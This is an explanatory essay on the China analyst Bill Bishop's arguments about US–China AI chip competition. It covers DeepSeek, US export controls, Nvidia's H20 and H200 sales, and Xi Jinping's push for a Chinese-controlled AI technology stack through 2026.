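# Bill Bishop on US–China AI competition and the danger of underrating China

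## Who Bill Bishop is, and the argument over Chinese AI up to February 2025

Bill Bishop is an American writer on Chinese politics. He publishes Sinocism, a newsletter that follows the Chinese Communist Party largely through its own documents and press, and co-hosts a weekly podcast, Sharp China. Since early 2025 he has written and spoken often about US–China competition over artificial intelligence. His central argument is that Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants Chinese AI to run on technology that China controls, and that Americans who expect China to remain a dependent customer for their chips are misreading him. The argument took shape after January 2025, when a little-known Chinese company, DeepSeek, released a model that rivalled the best American ones at what looked like a fraction of the cost.

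### Career, newsletter and method

Bishop's background is in business and China rather than computer science. He was an exchange student at Peking University in the spring of 1989, and told the podcaster Brian Morrissey that he attended about three weeks of classes before his teachers went on strike to join the Tiananmen protests. According to the Lowy Institute's biographical page *Bill Bishop*, he lived in Beijing again from 1991 to 1993 and from 2005 to 2015. He has lived in Washington since. Between those two stays in Beijing, he took a master's degree at Johns Hopkins and, in 1997, co-founded the financial news site MarketWatch, where he worked on the business side until Dow Jones bought it. He then returned to Beijing to build an online games company, which failed. "We were idiots," he told Morrissey, explaining that the market was large but they executed badly.

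Sinocism began as a blog Bishop wrote while looking after his children. Substack, the newsletter platform that later hosted it, says it started in 2011, while Bishop has said late 2011 or January 2012. In the spring of 2012, during the scandal around Bo Xilai, a senior politician whose wife had murdered a British man, a friend of Bishop's posted a link to the blog on Weibo, a Chinese service resembling Twitter. The friend had millions of followers, and for about twelve hours Bishop had more traffic than ever before. Censors then blocked the site permanently, and he switched to email.

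In October 2017 Bishop became the first writer on Substack, bringing about 30,000 free subscribers with him. The list had passed 90,000 by July 2021, when Turvill (2021) reported in *The original Substacker* that a single-digit percentage of subscribers paid. In *Get smarter about China*, Bishop tells prospective subscribers that the list is now nearly 400,000. The daily edition goes out four times a week. He described himself to Turvill as an "analyst, commentator and meta-editor", and does not call himself a journalist. The description is fair, since most issues consist of excerpts, translations and links, with a sentence or two of his judgement between them.

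Bishop's way of reading party texts is clearest in an issue from October 2022, during the party congress that gave Xi a third term as leader. The party's leader delivers a long report at each congress, and the drafters reuse set phrases from earlier reports, so a changed phrase is seldom an accident. In *Party Congress; Period of Strategic Opportunity; Taiwan; EU-China*, Bishop (2022) compared the new report with its predecessors. The previous four had all placed China in a "period of strategic opportunity", a stretch of years in which the outside world would let it concentrate on growth. In the new report, Xi said that opportunities were arriving together with risks and challenges. Bishop concluded that the leadership appeared to have changed its assessment of the geopolitical situation significantly. This method is good for working out what the leadership thinks and what it wants officials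 to do, but much weaker for judging whether they can do it, which matters a great deal in a dispute about chips.

Sharp China started that autumn. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, announced it just after 27 October 2022, judging by the order of posts in Stratechery's *Daily Update*. The host is Andrew Sharp, a former sportswriter who practised law in Washington for two years before he joined Stratechery. Thompson wrote that he had always wanted more of Bishop's own opinions on the news, and that the show would give Bishop room to share them. As a result, much of what Bishop has said about AI is in conversation, where he speaks more loosely than he writes.

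Most of Bishop's public comments on dealing with Beijing before 2025 date from the first Trump administration's trade war. According to CNBC headlines about his appearances, which Bishop reproduces, he said in December 2018 that it was unrealistic to expect China to meet every American demand, and a month later that the Chinese were negotiating from vulnerability. Another headline has him saying that Trump was right to call China's bluff. So he believed at the time that Washington had leverage, though not enough to get everything it asked for. In 2021 he told Turvill that he would not be writing the newsletter if he still lived in Beijing, because it would cause him "all sorts of problems".

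### Chips and export controls

People in the industry picture AI as a stack, with chips at the bottom, then the software that programs them, then models, then applications. Nvidia, a Californian company, is strong in the bottom two layers. Its processors lead the field, and most developers write for its software, CUDA, so a company that switches to another maker's chips has to rework and retest its code.

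AI chips are used for training and inference. In training, engineers run huge amounts of text through thousands of linked processors and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. This requires the most powerful chips and fast links between them. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, which weaker chips can do if their memory supplies data quickly enough.

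On 7 October 2022, nine days before Xi delivered his congress report, the Biden administration issued rules that stopped Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their best AI processors to China. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, described the ban at the time in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. The rules also required hard-to-get licences for advanced chipmaking equipment. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, judged that they aimed to "fatally undermine" China's ability to manufacture advanced AI chips at all.

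The limits were numerical, so Nvidia designed chips to fit beneath them. It slowed the connections between its processors and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800, which Gregory Allen of CSIS discussed in testimony to Congress in April 2025, became important to DeepSeek. Washington extended the limits to cover these chips in October 2023. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much less computing power but keeps fast memory, so it remained useful for inference.

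Some analysts expected the controls to push China towards making its own chips. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* predicted in 2022 that they would confirm Beijing's belief, held since Trump's first-term measures against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, that the United States meant to block China's rise. The paper said China would probably "double down" on self-reliance in response. If that is right, China's drive to make its own chips began before the 2022 rules, and lifting them might not end it.

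Bishop (2022), *20th Party Congress; Chinese Modernization; Chip controls; UK consulate beatdown*, his issue of 17 October 2022, covered both Xi's report and the chip controls. In a column for the news site Semafor, Bishop described the report as mixing "triumphalism, aspiration, besiegement and global ambition". Thompson interviewed him and Sharp for the podcast's first anniversary on the afternoon of 15 November 2023, while Xi and President Biden were meeting near San Francisco. Sinocism's summary is titled *A Sharp Tech and Sharp China Crossover on the Chip Ban*, and Stratechery's *Sharp Tech* page lists AI in China as another subject they covered. Neither summary gives the three men's positions.

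### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand as early as 2021, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Anyone could download it for free. Ball (2025) noted in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that R1 was the first model to publicly match OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, ahead of Google, Meta and Anthropic.

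A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day. Investors had assumed that whoever could buy the most chips would lead in AI, and a cheap, open model from China put that in doubt. The American giants' position and Nvidia's future sales both looked less secure, and a discussion at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised the possibility that the industry had built too many data centres. Trump spoke of a "wake-up call". *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) described US policy as swinging "from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt". Only a week before R1 appeared, the outgoing administration had published a plan to regulate the spread of AI chips worldwide.

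On the day of the crash, Bishop (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek deep sixes US tech stocks; Wang Yi-Rubio call* that the sell-off "looks overblown", though he warned readers not to take investment advice from him. He called DeepSeek's engineers world-class and credited them with some very good innovations, but thought they had spent far more than the $6 million or so that people were quoting. He also noted that the company's leaders kept saying it could not get enough advanced chips. Liang had told Premier Li Qiang so on 20 January, the day of R1's release, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Bishop quoted.

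CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reached much the same view of the costs, estimating that DeepSeek had probably spent closer to $1 billion once its stockpiled chips and earlier research were included. On the chip shortage, the newsletter ChinaTalk quoted Liang as saying that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power to get the same result, and that a further twofold gap in data efficiency brought the disadvantage to four times. Liang had a motive to blame foreign restrictions when talking to his premier, but his complaint matches what the company was doing. In February, Bishop (2025) relayed in *Trump China deal?; DeepSeek raising funds, wants more Nvidia chips?* a report by the technology news site The Information that Liang had talked to staff about using a data centre in Malaysia to get access to Nvidia chips better than the H20. Bishop thought this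 threw "cold water" on some of what he called the "disinfo bombardment" around DeepSeek.

He then turned to what Washington would do, reading an Nvidia press statement much as he reads the *People's Daily*. The company had praised DeepSeek, stressed that its chips complied with export controls, and added that inference needs large numbers of Nvidia processors. Bishop took this to mean that DeepSeek's methods would raise demand for chips like the H20. He wrote that he would not be surprised if the Trump administration banned the H20, which was presumably not the conclusion Nvidia intended. The administration banned it that spring, then reversed the ban after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, as TBPN Digest's *Bill Bishop on why selling H20 chips to China is strategically naive* (2025) recounts. In the passage about a possible ban, Bishop also called the H20 "the best inference chip on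 the market", which was too generous. It was the best chip Nvidia could sell in China without a licence, but the company had stronger ones for customers elsewhere.

Bishop thought giving the model away was "a brilliant move". He expected it to further divide America and its close allies from the rest of the world over AI, especially from poorer countries, whatever Washington decided about exports.

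Later that week he and Sharp took time out of the Lunar New Year holiday to record an episode on DeepSeek. In *Happy Lunar New Year and A Few Thoughts on DeepSeek*, Bishop listed its topics, which included the company's origins, its prospects in China after Liang's meeting with the premier, and how the US government might respond. They also discussed distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing with OpenAI's models. This matters for judging how far the Chinese had really come, since a lab that distils gets some of its progress from the leader it is chasing. The public notes list the subjects discussed but not the hosts' conclusions.

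### Had the controls failed?

Bishop presented the policy question as a choice between two views of the controls. People in industry were arguing that the controls had failed, while he was hearing from people with a national security background that they had "not been stringent enough". He did not choose between these views in that issue, and said the debate would be interesting to watch.

Within two days, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls were failing because scarcity had taught Chinese engineers to do more with less. Rules meant to slow Chinese AI might be speeding it up, it said, while American companies lost sales. Supporters of the controls had a strong reply: DeepSeek had been able to buy the A800 and H800 legally for a full year. IGCC, a University of California institute that studies international conflict, pointed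 out that both chips are still very good for training. If Washington had acted sooner, R1 would have taken longer and been harder to build. The Wire China's *DeepSeek’s Lesson* (2025) also argued that computing power remained the key to long-term advantage, and called for smarter controls.

The chronology seriously weakens the claim that the controls failed. R1 shows what a gifted team could do with chips bought through a loophole, but it offers little evidence about the tighter rules of October 2023, which had barely had time to work. The chronology doesn't refute the Brookings point about incentives, though, because a company can be short of chips and still learn from the shortage. Even CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which supports the controls, concluded in March that they could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

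Xi was also building closer ties with China's technology companies, and on 17 February he met leading private entrepreneurs, including Liang. Bishop (2025), in *Xi convenes private enterprise symposium; Wang Yi in Munich; Taiwan*, translated the official account in full and compared the meeting with similar ones in 2018 and 2020. At the 2020 meeting, Xi had named several patriotic entrepreneurs from China's past who had ended up "donating" their assets to the country. Bishop sardonically counted it as good news that Xi left them out this time. He thought such a meeting "should not be needed at all", but that a weak economy and the technology war meant the leadership needed its best private firms to help in "breaking through the technology chokeholds". Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, which designs China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips, also spoke. According to CSIS, he told Xi that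 his earlier worries about the country's lack of advanced chips had eased.

Two days after that meeting, Bishop released a joint episode with Thompson, who was standing in for Sharp. Thompson is Bishop's friend and business partner, and had persuaded him to charge for Sinocism. They discussed Xi's meeting, then held what Sinocism's *Xi Jinping and China's Tech Companies* calls "an extended debate on the chip ban", about its long-term consequences and whether Washington could still change course. The notes do not attribute arguments to either man, but both were writing on the subject that month.

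Thompson doubted the ban but was not certain he was right. Within days, he wrote on Stratechery that ending it might be a mistake, but he hoped that those who wanted more restrictions realised they could be wrong too. His essay that week, "AI Promise and Chip Precariousness", called for drastic action. On 27 February he went through its proposals on his podcast Sharp Tech, in the episode *AI Promises and Chip Precariousness, Policy Recommendations and a Changing World* (2025). He proposed lifting the ban on chips and tightening controls on the equipment for making them, and he discussed both in the context of tensions over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. China could then buy finished processors but would find it harder to produce its own, so it would still depend on foreign suppliers.

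Bishop had not published a comparable plan, but he had evidence that chips were DeepSeek's bottleneck, and he was wary of the way trade creates lobbyists. When Toyota announced an electric car plant in Shanghai, Bishop (2025) called it "smart of the PRC" in *Foreign leaders meet with Xi; US-China; Lu Shaye; Tesla; Modernization; DeepSeek*. Toyota had already pressed the Japanese government not to join some of the American chip controls, and he expected it to press harder with more at stake in China. On the day the debate came out, Bishop remarked that if Trump struck a grand bargain with Xi, DeepSeek might be able to buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

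Thompson's remedy keeps China dependent only if Chinese companies want to keep buying American chips and their government lets them. Xi told them his position at a Politburo session on AI in April 2025.

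## April to August 2025: Xi's call for a Chinese AI stack and the dispute with Nvidia

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior officials, met for a study session on AI. These sessions happen about every six weeks. An outside expert lectures, Xi sets out the party's position, and state media publish an account of his remarks, known as a readout. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk wrote that lecturers can spend months preparing and rehearse three times. Xi uses the sessions mainly to broadcast views he already holds, but officials act on what he says. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted the readout of a session held two years earlier.

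### Bishop's reading of the readout

Bishop translated the full readout in Sinocism, under the title "April Politburo Study Session on AI is bad news for Nvidia". The bad news was in one passage, where Xi told officials to concentrate resources on "core technologies such as high-end chips and foundational software", and to build an "independent, controllable, and collaboratively functioning AI foundational hardware and software system". "Independent, controllable" translates *zizhu kekong*, a stock party phrase. Graham Webster, who edited specialists' comments on the session for the *Forum* of Stanford's DigiChina, explains it as freedom from problematic foreign dependencies or interference. A month later Bishop gave his own reading, "a de-Nvidia'd Chinese technology stack".

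Xi named no company, but Nvidia led in both chips and software, so a system that Washington cannot cut off would have to replace both. The readout contains no deadline and no order to stop buying American chips in the meantime, and Xi conceded that China still had "shortcomings" in basic theory and core technology. From the readout alone, a reader could fairly conclude that he wanted China to stop relying on Nvidia eventually and to use its chips until then.

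Bishop called the session more evidence that the two countries had reached "the point of no return" in building separate AI systems, "no matter how much the US might pull back on export controls". His dispute with Nvidia depends on this forecast of how Beijing would respond to concessions. The timing gives the forecast some support. The Trump administration had restricted the H20 sixteen days before the session. If preparation normally takes months, the party had probably put AI on the Politburo's agenda before that decision, though Xi could have sharpened his remarks afterwards.

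Bishop noted two other passages. In one, Xi called for AI to spread faster through industry and the wider economy. In the other, Xi offered to help poorer countries build their own AI, which Bishop thought read like "a smart response" to the AI Diffusion rule, Biden's January plan to ration chips among three tiers of countries. Bishop did not single out the paragraph on risk, although his subscribers could read it in the translation. In Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which CSET translated, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for new laws and systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies.

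Several other readers thought Xi's remarks on AI risk were the main news. At DigiChina, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called them Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, pointed out that the leadership had never before described AI risks as unprecedented, and that documents at this level usually contain a sentence or two on safety. Even so, they concluded that Xi was amplifying existing policy. ChinaTalk's contributor found the language on risk the most striking part of the text, but expected the leaders' actions to show whether they meant it.

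None of them disputed Bishop's point about chips. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the same sentence as a "direct response" to what Chinese leaders probably saw as an existential threat, falling behind in AI while the United States restricted their access to it. Others stressed how little had changed. Helen Toner of CSET noted that the readout did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an old-school specialist in computer vision. ChinaTalk's contributor considered the call for self-reliance familiar, since Xi had made it at the only previous session on AI, in 2018. This continuity mostly supports Bishop's point, because a goal that had lasted seven years was unlikely to disappear when Washington relaxed a rule. But it also means that April 2025 was not a turning point. Bishop's selection suits a reader wondering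 about Nvidia's prospects, but it is a poor guide to what Xi thinks about AI as a whole.

### Huang's argument and Bishop's answer

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for selling to China in a May 2025 CNBC interview that Bishop quoted at length in Sinocism. Huang said that China has half of the world's AI researchers, and that a computing platform wins by having the most developers, as Windows and the iPhone did. If Chinese developers build on American chips and software, he argued, their AI will run best on American technology. Other countries, which will adopt "technology from one country or another", will then have good reason to choose the American kind. If Nvidia stays out of China, he said, those developers will build a rival platform instead.

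Huang was still arguing this a year later. According to an unofficial transcript, *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek brought out a model on Huawei's chips first. Patel asked why a model that can run on anyone's chips would stop doing so. Huang replied that engineers might optimise it for Huawei's design. His argument depends on this possibility, because if models are easy to move between chips, having the most developers gives a chipmaker little lasting advantage.

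"Huang is not wrong," Bishop wrote, agreeing that lock-in to Nvidia's products was powerful, but he argued that Chinese developers would not be the ones to decide. He agreed that in the near term Chinese companies, and even government and military bodies, would happily buy Nvidia's chips, which were still better than domestic ones. But Huang's goal conflicted with Xi's, and officials were pushing a "massive effort" from the top of the system to replace Nvidia. Bishop, who called Huang's motive "obviou$$", concluded that China was "probably a lost cause for the company".

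### The H20 ban and its reversal

TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, reported that the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on 9 April. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explained on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that officials used "is-informed" letters, which stop a company from selling a product and take effect much faster than a new regulation. Nvidia estimated that it would lose $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

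Huang took his case to Trump at the White House on 10 July, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Four days later Nvidia said that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had "assured" it of licences, in a statement quoted in Trivium China's *US to greenlight resumption of Nvidia H20 chip sales to China* (2025). S&P Global (2025) reported that members of Congress asked Trump to reconsider. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the decision on CNBC with a cruder version of Huang's argument. He said America was not selling China even its third-best chips and aimed to sell enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack".

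On 10 August Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, reported that both companies would give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling the chips in China in exchange for the licences. Trump said the next day that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had bargained him down. He also called the H20 "obsolete". OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) noted that it was unclear what legal authority he had for the arrangement.

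The historian Chris Miller wrote in the *Financial Times* that Trump's reversal looked like a straightforward win for China, yet the Chinese government ordered regulators to check Nvidia's chips for "loopholes and back doors" (*Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the company to a meeting and reportedly warned Chinese firms against buying the H20, according to the August notes for Sinocism's *Sharp China*. Bloomberg carried a similar report on 12 August.

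Bishop appeared on the technology show TBPN on 15 August. The hosts had invited him to make his case after he used the show's comments to heckle the previous day's guest, who defended the sales. Bishop supported selling American chips abroad, but not to China. He thought Trump had been right to scrap the AI Diffusion rule, and that getting the rest of the world hooked on the American stack "makes a lot of sense". He called the idea that sales would keep China addicted "fundamentally naive" because it assumed an ordinary market. He said the party understood perfectly well what Nvidia was trying to do and had decided against it.

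Bishop considered two explanations for the warnings against the H20. Beijing might be bargaining for a better chip, or parts of the system might really want to end their reliance on American ones. He leaned towards the second. His evidence included a *Financial Times* report that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips even though this delayed its next model. By late August, in *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity* (2025), Bishop was arguing that Lutnick's remark had strengthened the security officials, bureaucrats and domestic chipmakers who already wanted Nvidia out. Many Chinese companies wanted the best technology and did not want to depend on Huawei, but Alibaba had not wanted regulators to put it through the "meat grinder" either, and private education companies had not wanted the government to destroy their industry. "Party and security forces matter more than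 market forces or corporate preferences," he wrote. He called the addiction theory a variant of the "China Fantasy", the journalist James Mann's phrase for the belief that trade would make China liberal.

These examples show that the party can override companies, but not that it will do so completely whenever it has a preference. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist who followed Bishop on TBPN, described a government trying to satisfy two groups. Model developers wanted Nvidia's chips because they had learned to write for its software at university, while a dozen or so domestic chipmakers wanted its market share. He expected state-owned buyers such as China Mobile to favour Huawei and similar firms, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to keep buying mostly Nvidia if they could get licences. He also cited a leaked talk in which a senior Chinese computer scientist warned against letting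 Huawei dominate the country's AI stack. Goodrich opposed the sales as firmly as Bishop did, so he was not arguing on Nvidia's behalf. On his account, the shift away from American chips would be partial and slow, and companies' preferences would still have some influence.

Nvidia's results at the end of August did not settle whether Chinese firms were refusing to buy the H20. Bishop led his issue of 28 August with the news that the company had sold none to customers in China in its second quarter. That quarter ended in late July, before the licences arrived, so the figure is almost no evidence either way. The forecast is better evidence, because Nvidia left the H20 out of its outlook for the following quarter, citing "geopolitical issues" that it did not explain. It said it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if those were resolved.

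### Whether the sales would help China

On TBPN, Bishop said Nvidia's chips would help China "fill the gap" between what it needed and what Huawei could supply, and that without them the American lead would hold or even grow. He needed this claim to show that selling the chips would harm the United States. His claim that sales would not keep China dependent was not enough, because if Beijing was going to build its own stack anyway, Nvidia might as well take the money in the meantime.

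The figures for 2025 support him on inference. Heim compared the H20 with the H100, a leading chip that Nvidia could not sell in China. The H20 had only about a seventh of the H100's computing power, but its memory was faster, moving four terabytes of data a second. Huawei's Ascend 910C moved 3.2 terabytes a second, and since December 2024 American rules had stopped Huawei from buying more of the memory it used. So Trump was wrong to call the H20 obsolete. Heim thought the number of chips mattered even more. Lutnick had put Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, while projections for H20 sales ran to a million. On those figures, a year of H20 sales would have added about six times as much memory bandwidth as Huawei's entire output. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* states the general principle that a country's computing power depends on the quality of its chips multiplied by their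 quantity.

The H20 is much less useful for training. Heim answered that the line between training and inference had blurred, because developers train new models partly on the text that reasoning models produce.

It is harder to say whether a stronger Chinese AI industry damages American security. One of TBPN's hosts suggested to Goodrich that if AI was no longer advancing rapidly towards superintelligence, the H20 would mostly help Chinese companies run their businesses a little better, which sounds like ordinary trade. Goodrich replied that the same chips could run automated hacking, disinformation aimed at Taiwan, and software that sorts incoming battlefield communications. Those were mostly forecasts, and he did not estimate how much the H20 itself would add. Miller's argument is less speculative. He said on ChinaTalk that American political influence would shrink if other countries came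 to rely on Chinese models and cloud services.

The two halves of Bishop's argument are also in tension. The harder Beijing pushes companies to avoid American chips, the less those chips can help China. If Chinese companies did buy a million of them, many developers would keep writing for CUDA for several more years, which is roughly what Huang wanted. Bishop's position is consistent if China buys American chips now and replaces them later, as Heim expected. The big Chinese cloud companies were already buying Huawei's chips alongside Nvidia's because they did not know when Washington would next cut them off, and Heim worried that further sales would subsidise the transition.

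There are two other arguments for selling. First, every chip Nvidia sells in China is a sale that Huawei loses, along with the revenue and experience. This holds only as long as Beijing does not reserve part of the market for domestic chips, and Goodrich expected it to reserve state contracts for them. Second, Thompson had argued that China would be less likely to attack Taiwan if it still depended on chips made there. Heim accepted this "on the margin". Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, thought AI hardware would be about the twelfth thing on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding on war, and Miller added that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan go into phones and computers anyway. Neither argument gives much support for selling the H20, though the first would be stronger if Beijing let companies buy freely.

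### Do the controls cause self-reliance?

Huang complained that the controls had produced the rivals they were supposed to hold back. *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (Oelofse, 2025) reported that he had called the controls "a failure" because Chinese companies were turning to technology developed at home. Bishop's phrase "no matter how much" implies that by 2025 it hardly mattered what had started this shift.

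The best evidence that American pressure changed Chinese policy is a political science study, *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025). It compared about half a million articles on science and technology, published in more than 650 Chinese newspapers between 2005 and 2021, with policy documents and leaders' speeches. It found that for much of that period China promoted its own technology while staying closely connected to foreign research and suppliers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance, and in 2018 Washington began isolating Chinese technology companies. After each of these shocks, concern about security became more prominent and the government moved towards self-reliance and central control. The paper argues that such shocks shift policy by giving Chinese agencies with different priorities a common reason to change course.

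Borst's *The Economic Costs of China's Self-Reliance Drive* traces the drive back to the Korean War, when dozens of countries restricted trade with China. The Soviet Union withdrew its technical advisers in the 1960s, and Western governments imposed sanctions after the Tiananmen killings. A 2006 national plan already aimed to reduce reliance on foreign technology. Xi strongly advocated this goal when he took office in 2012, and according to Borst, the later conflict with Washington reinforced his existing resolve.

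The two accounts are compatible. China wanted its own technology long before anyone restricted the sale of AI chips, and American restrictions made that goal more urgent and more focused on security. Huang is therefore partly right about the past, but that is little reason to think relaxing the controls would undo their effect. If Tan and colleagues are right, Chinese officials learned from the restrictions that dependence was dangerous, and a new licence would not change their minds. But Tan and colleagues' data end in 2021, a year before the first controls on AI chips, so they cannot measure the effect of those controls.

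In the summer of 2025 Washington relaxed a chip control, and Beijing discouraged companies from taking advantage of it, as Bishop had predicted in April. But the chip was a weakened one, and within about four months the American government had banned it, allowed it again and attached a fee, while its commerce secretary said on television that the purpose was to get China addicted. Nobody tried offering China a first-rate chip on terms it could rely on, so Bishop's claim that no amount of American retreat would matter remains partly untested. Such an offer was unlikely, and Chinese officials would have had little reason to trust it.

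Self-reliance is also expensive. Subsidies to Chinese chipmakers reached 10% of their revenue in 2023, more than double the average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Borst. Tsinghua Unigroup, once one of China's most prominent chip companies, went bankrupt after taking tens of billions of renminbi in state loans and investment, and in 2022 the authorities arrested its head in a corruption investigation. China still relied on foreign firms for the most advanced chips. Borst thinks the wider campaign may also provoke the foreign restrictions it is meant to guard against. The delay to DeepSeek's model was a smaller setback from the same push for self-reliance. Bishop did not deny these problems but, speaking from the leadership's point of view, told TBPN that Beijing would lay the foundations for self-reliance "even if it takes us longer". If he was right, the waste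 and delay may affect how long China stays behind, but they are not a reason to expect Xi to change his mind.

Huang was lobbying to sell China a cut-down version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest and much more powerful design. In the 28 August issue, Bishop wrote that if Trump approved the chip and Chinese companies bought it in bulk, then his own reading was wrong and the objections to the H20 had been "more of a ploy" to get the better chip. If officials still told companies not to buy, he wrote, it would be hard to see how Nvidia's business in China could recover. The chip offered that winter was a different one, the H200.

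## October 2025 to April 2026: the H200 decision and Bishop's account of Chinese strengths

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the money. The chip dated from March 2024 and Nvidia had since moved on to Blackwell, but the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that most of the world's largest AI clusters still depended on the H200 and its predecessor, the H100. The H200 had more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025).

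### Why Trump allowed the sales

Trump had concluded that the sales carried less security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). His officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to sending enough to overwhelm Huawei. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, backed the sales to make Huawei compete with American companies in China.

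The claim about Huawei is half right. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Huawei chips to compete with a rack of 72 from Nvidia, using more chips because each is weaker. But Huawei's chip production limits how many systems it can build. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that even on generous assumptions Huawei would build fewer than 5,000 by 2027, while Nvidia built almost 300,000 comparable racks.

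Bishop and Sharp discussed the decision on their podcast that week. Bishop's show notes, *Trump's Plan to Sell Advanced Chips to China*, listed "dubious claims" in Trump's post and "searching for arguments in support of this policy change" among the topics. The White House had said that the chips, which are made for Nvidia in Taiwan, would undergo a "security inspection" in the United States on their way to China. In his newsletter, *Central Economic Work Conference concludes; Five Musts and Eight Key Tasks; US-Japan-China*, Bishop (2025) called the inspection a ruse. American law restricts taxes on exports, so the government would bring the chips into the country, charge the 25% as an import tariff, and send them on to China. He thought the story was bad for Nvidia, because the "more paranoid parts" of the Chinese system might assume that the inspectors were adding back doors. If the National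 Security Agency did the inspections, he added, China might buy fewer chips than Nvidia hoped.

The day after the announcement, Trivium China's *China thinks twice about allowing imports of advanced Nvidia chips* (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Chinese regulators were discussing how to permit only limited access to the H200. By that Friday, Sacks was unsure the policy would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in remarks quoted in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), and he thought Beijing had figured out the American strategy. Bishop had said much the same on TBPN in August. However, Sacks was relying on news reports, and Beijing had not finished deciding.

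### Where the chips went

American licences came slowly. In January the Commerce Department agreed to review applications for the H200 one by one, and by May Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

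By then Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 imports. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but each had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. One source in the story, which AsiaOne carried as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), said that a server with eight H200s now cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier.

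On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's limits are one likely cause. But Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that Washington had issued new export rules the day before her announcement, so the halt does not clearly show that China refused the chips.

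The Hong Kong figure is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, roughly a tenth of what a chip in one of those servers cost a year earlier. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or places, or the stockpile is smaller than Reuters's two sources believed.

### Was China still a lost cause for Nvidia?

Bishop had explained on TBPN in February 2026 why Beijing might treat the H200 differently from the H20. He said China had not wanted the H20 because it could make decent inference chips itself. "They just can't make the chips they need for training," he said, and the H200 filled that gap. (The show's automatic transcript garbles names, but this passage is clear enough.) He expected Beijing to let companies buy the H200 provided they also bought Chinese chips, and to keep it out of some state-owned enterprises and laboratories.

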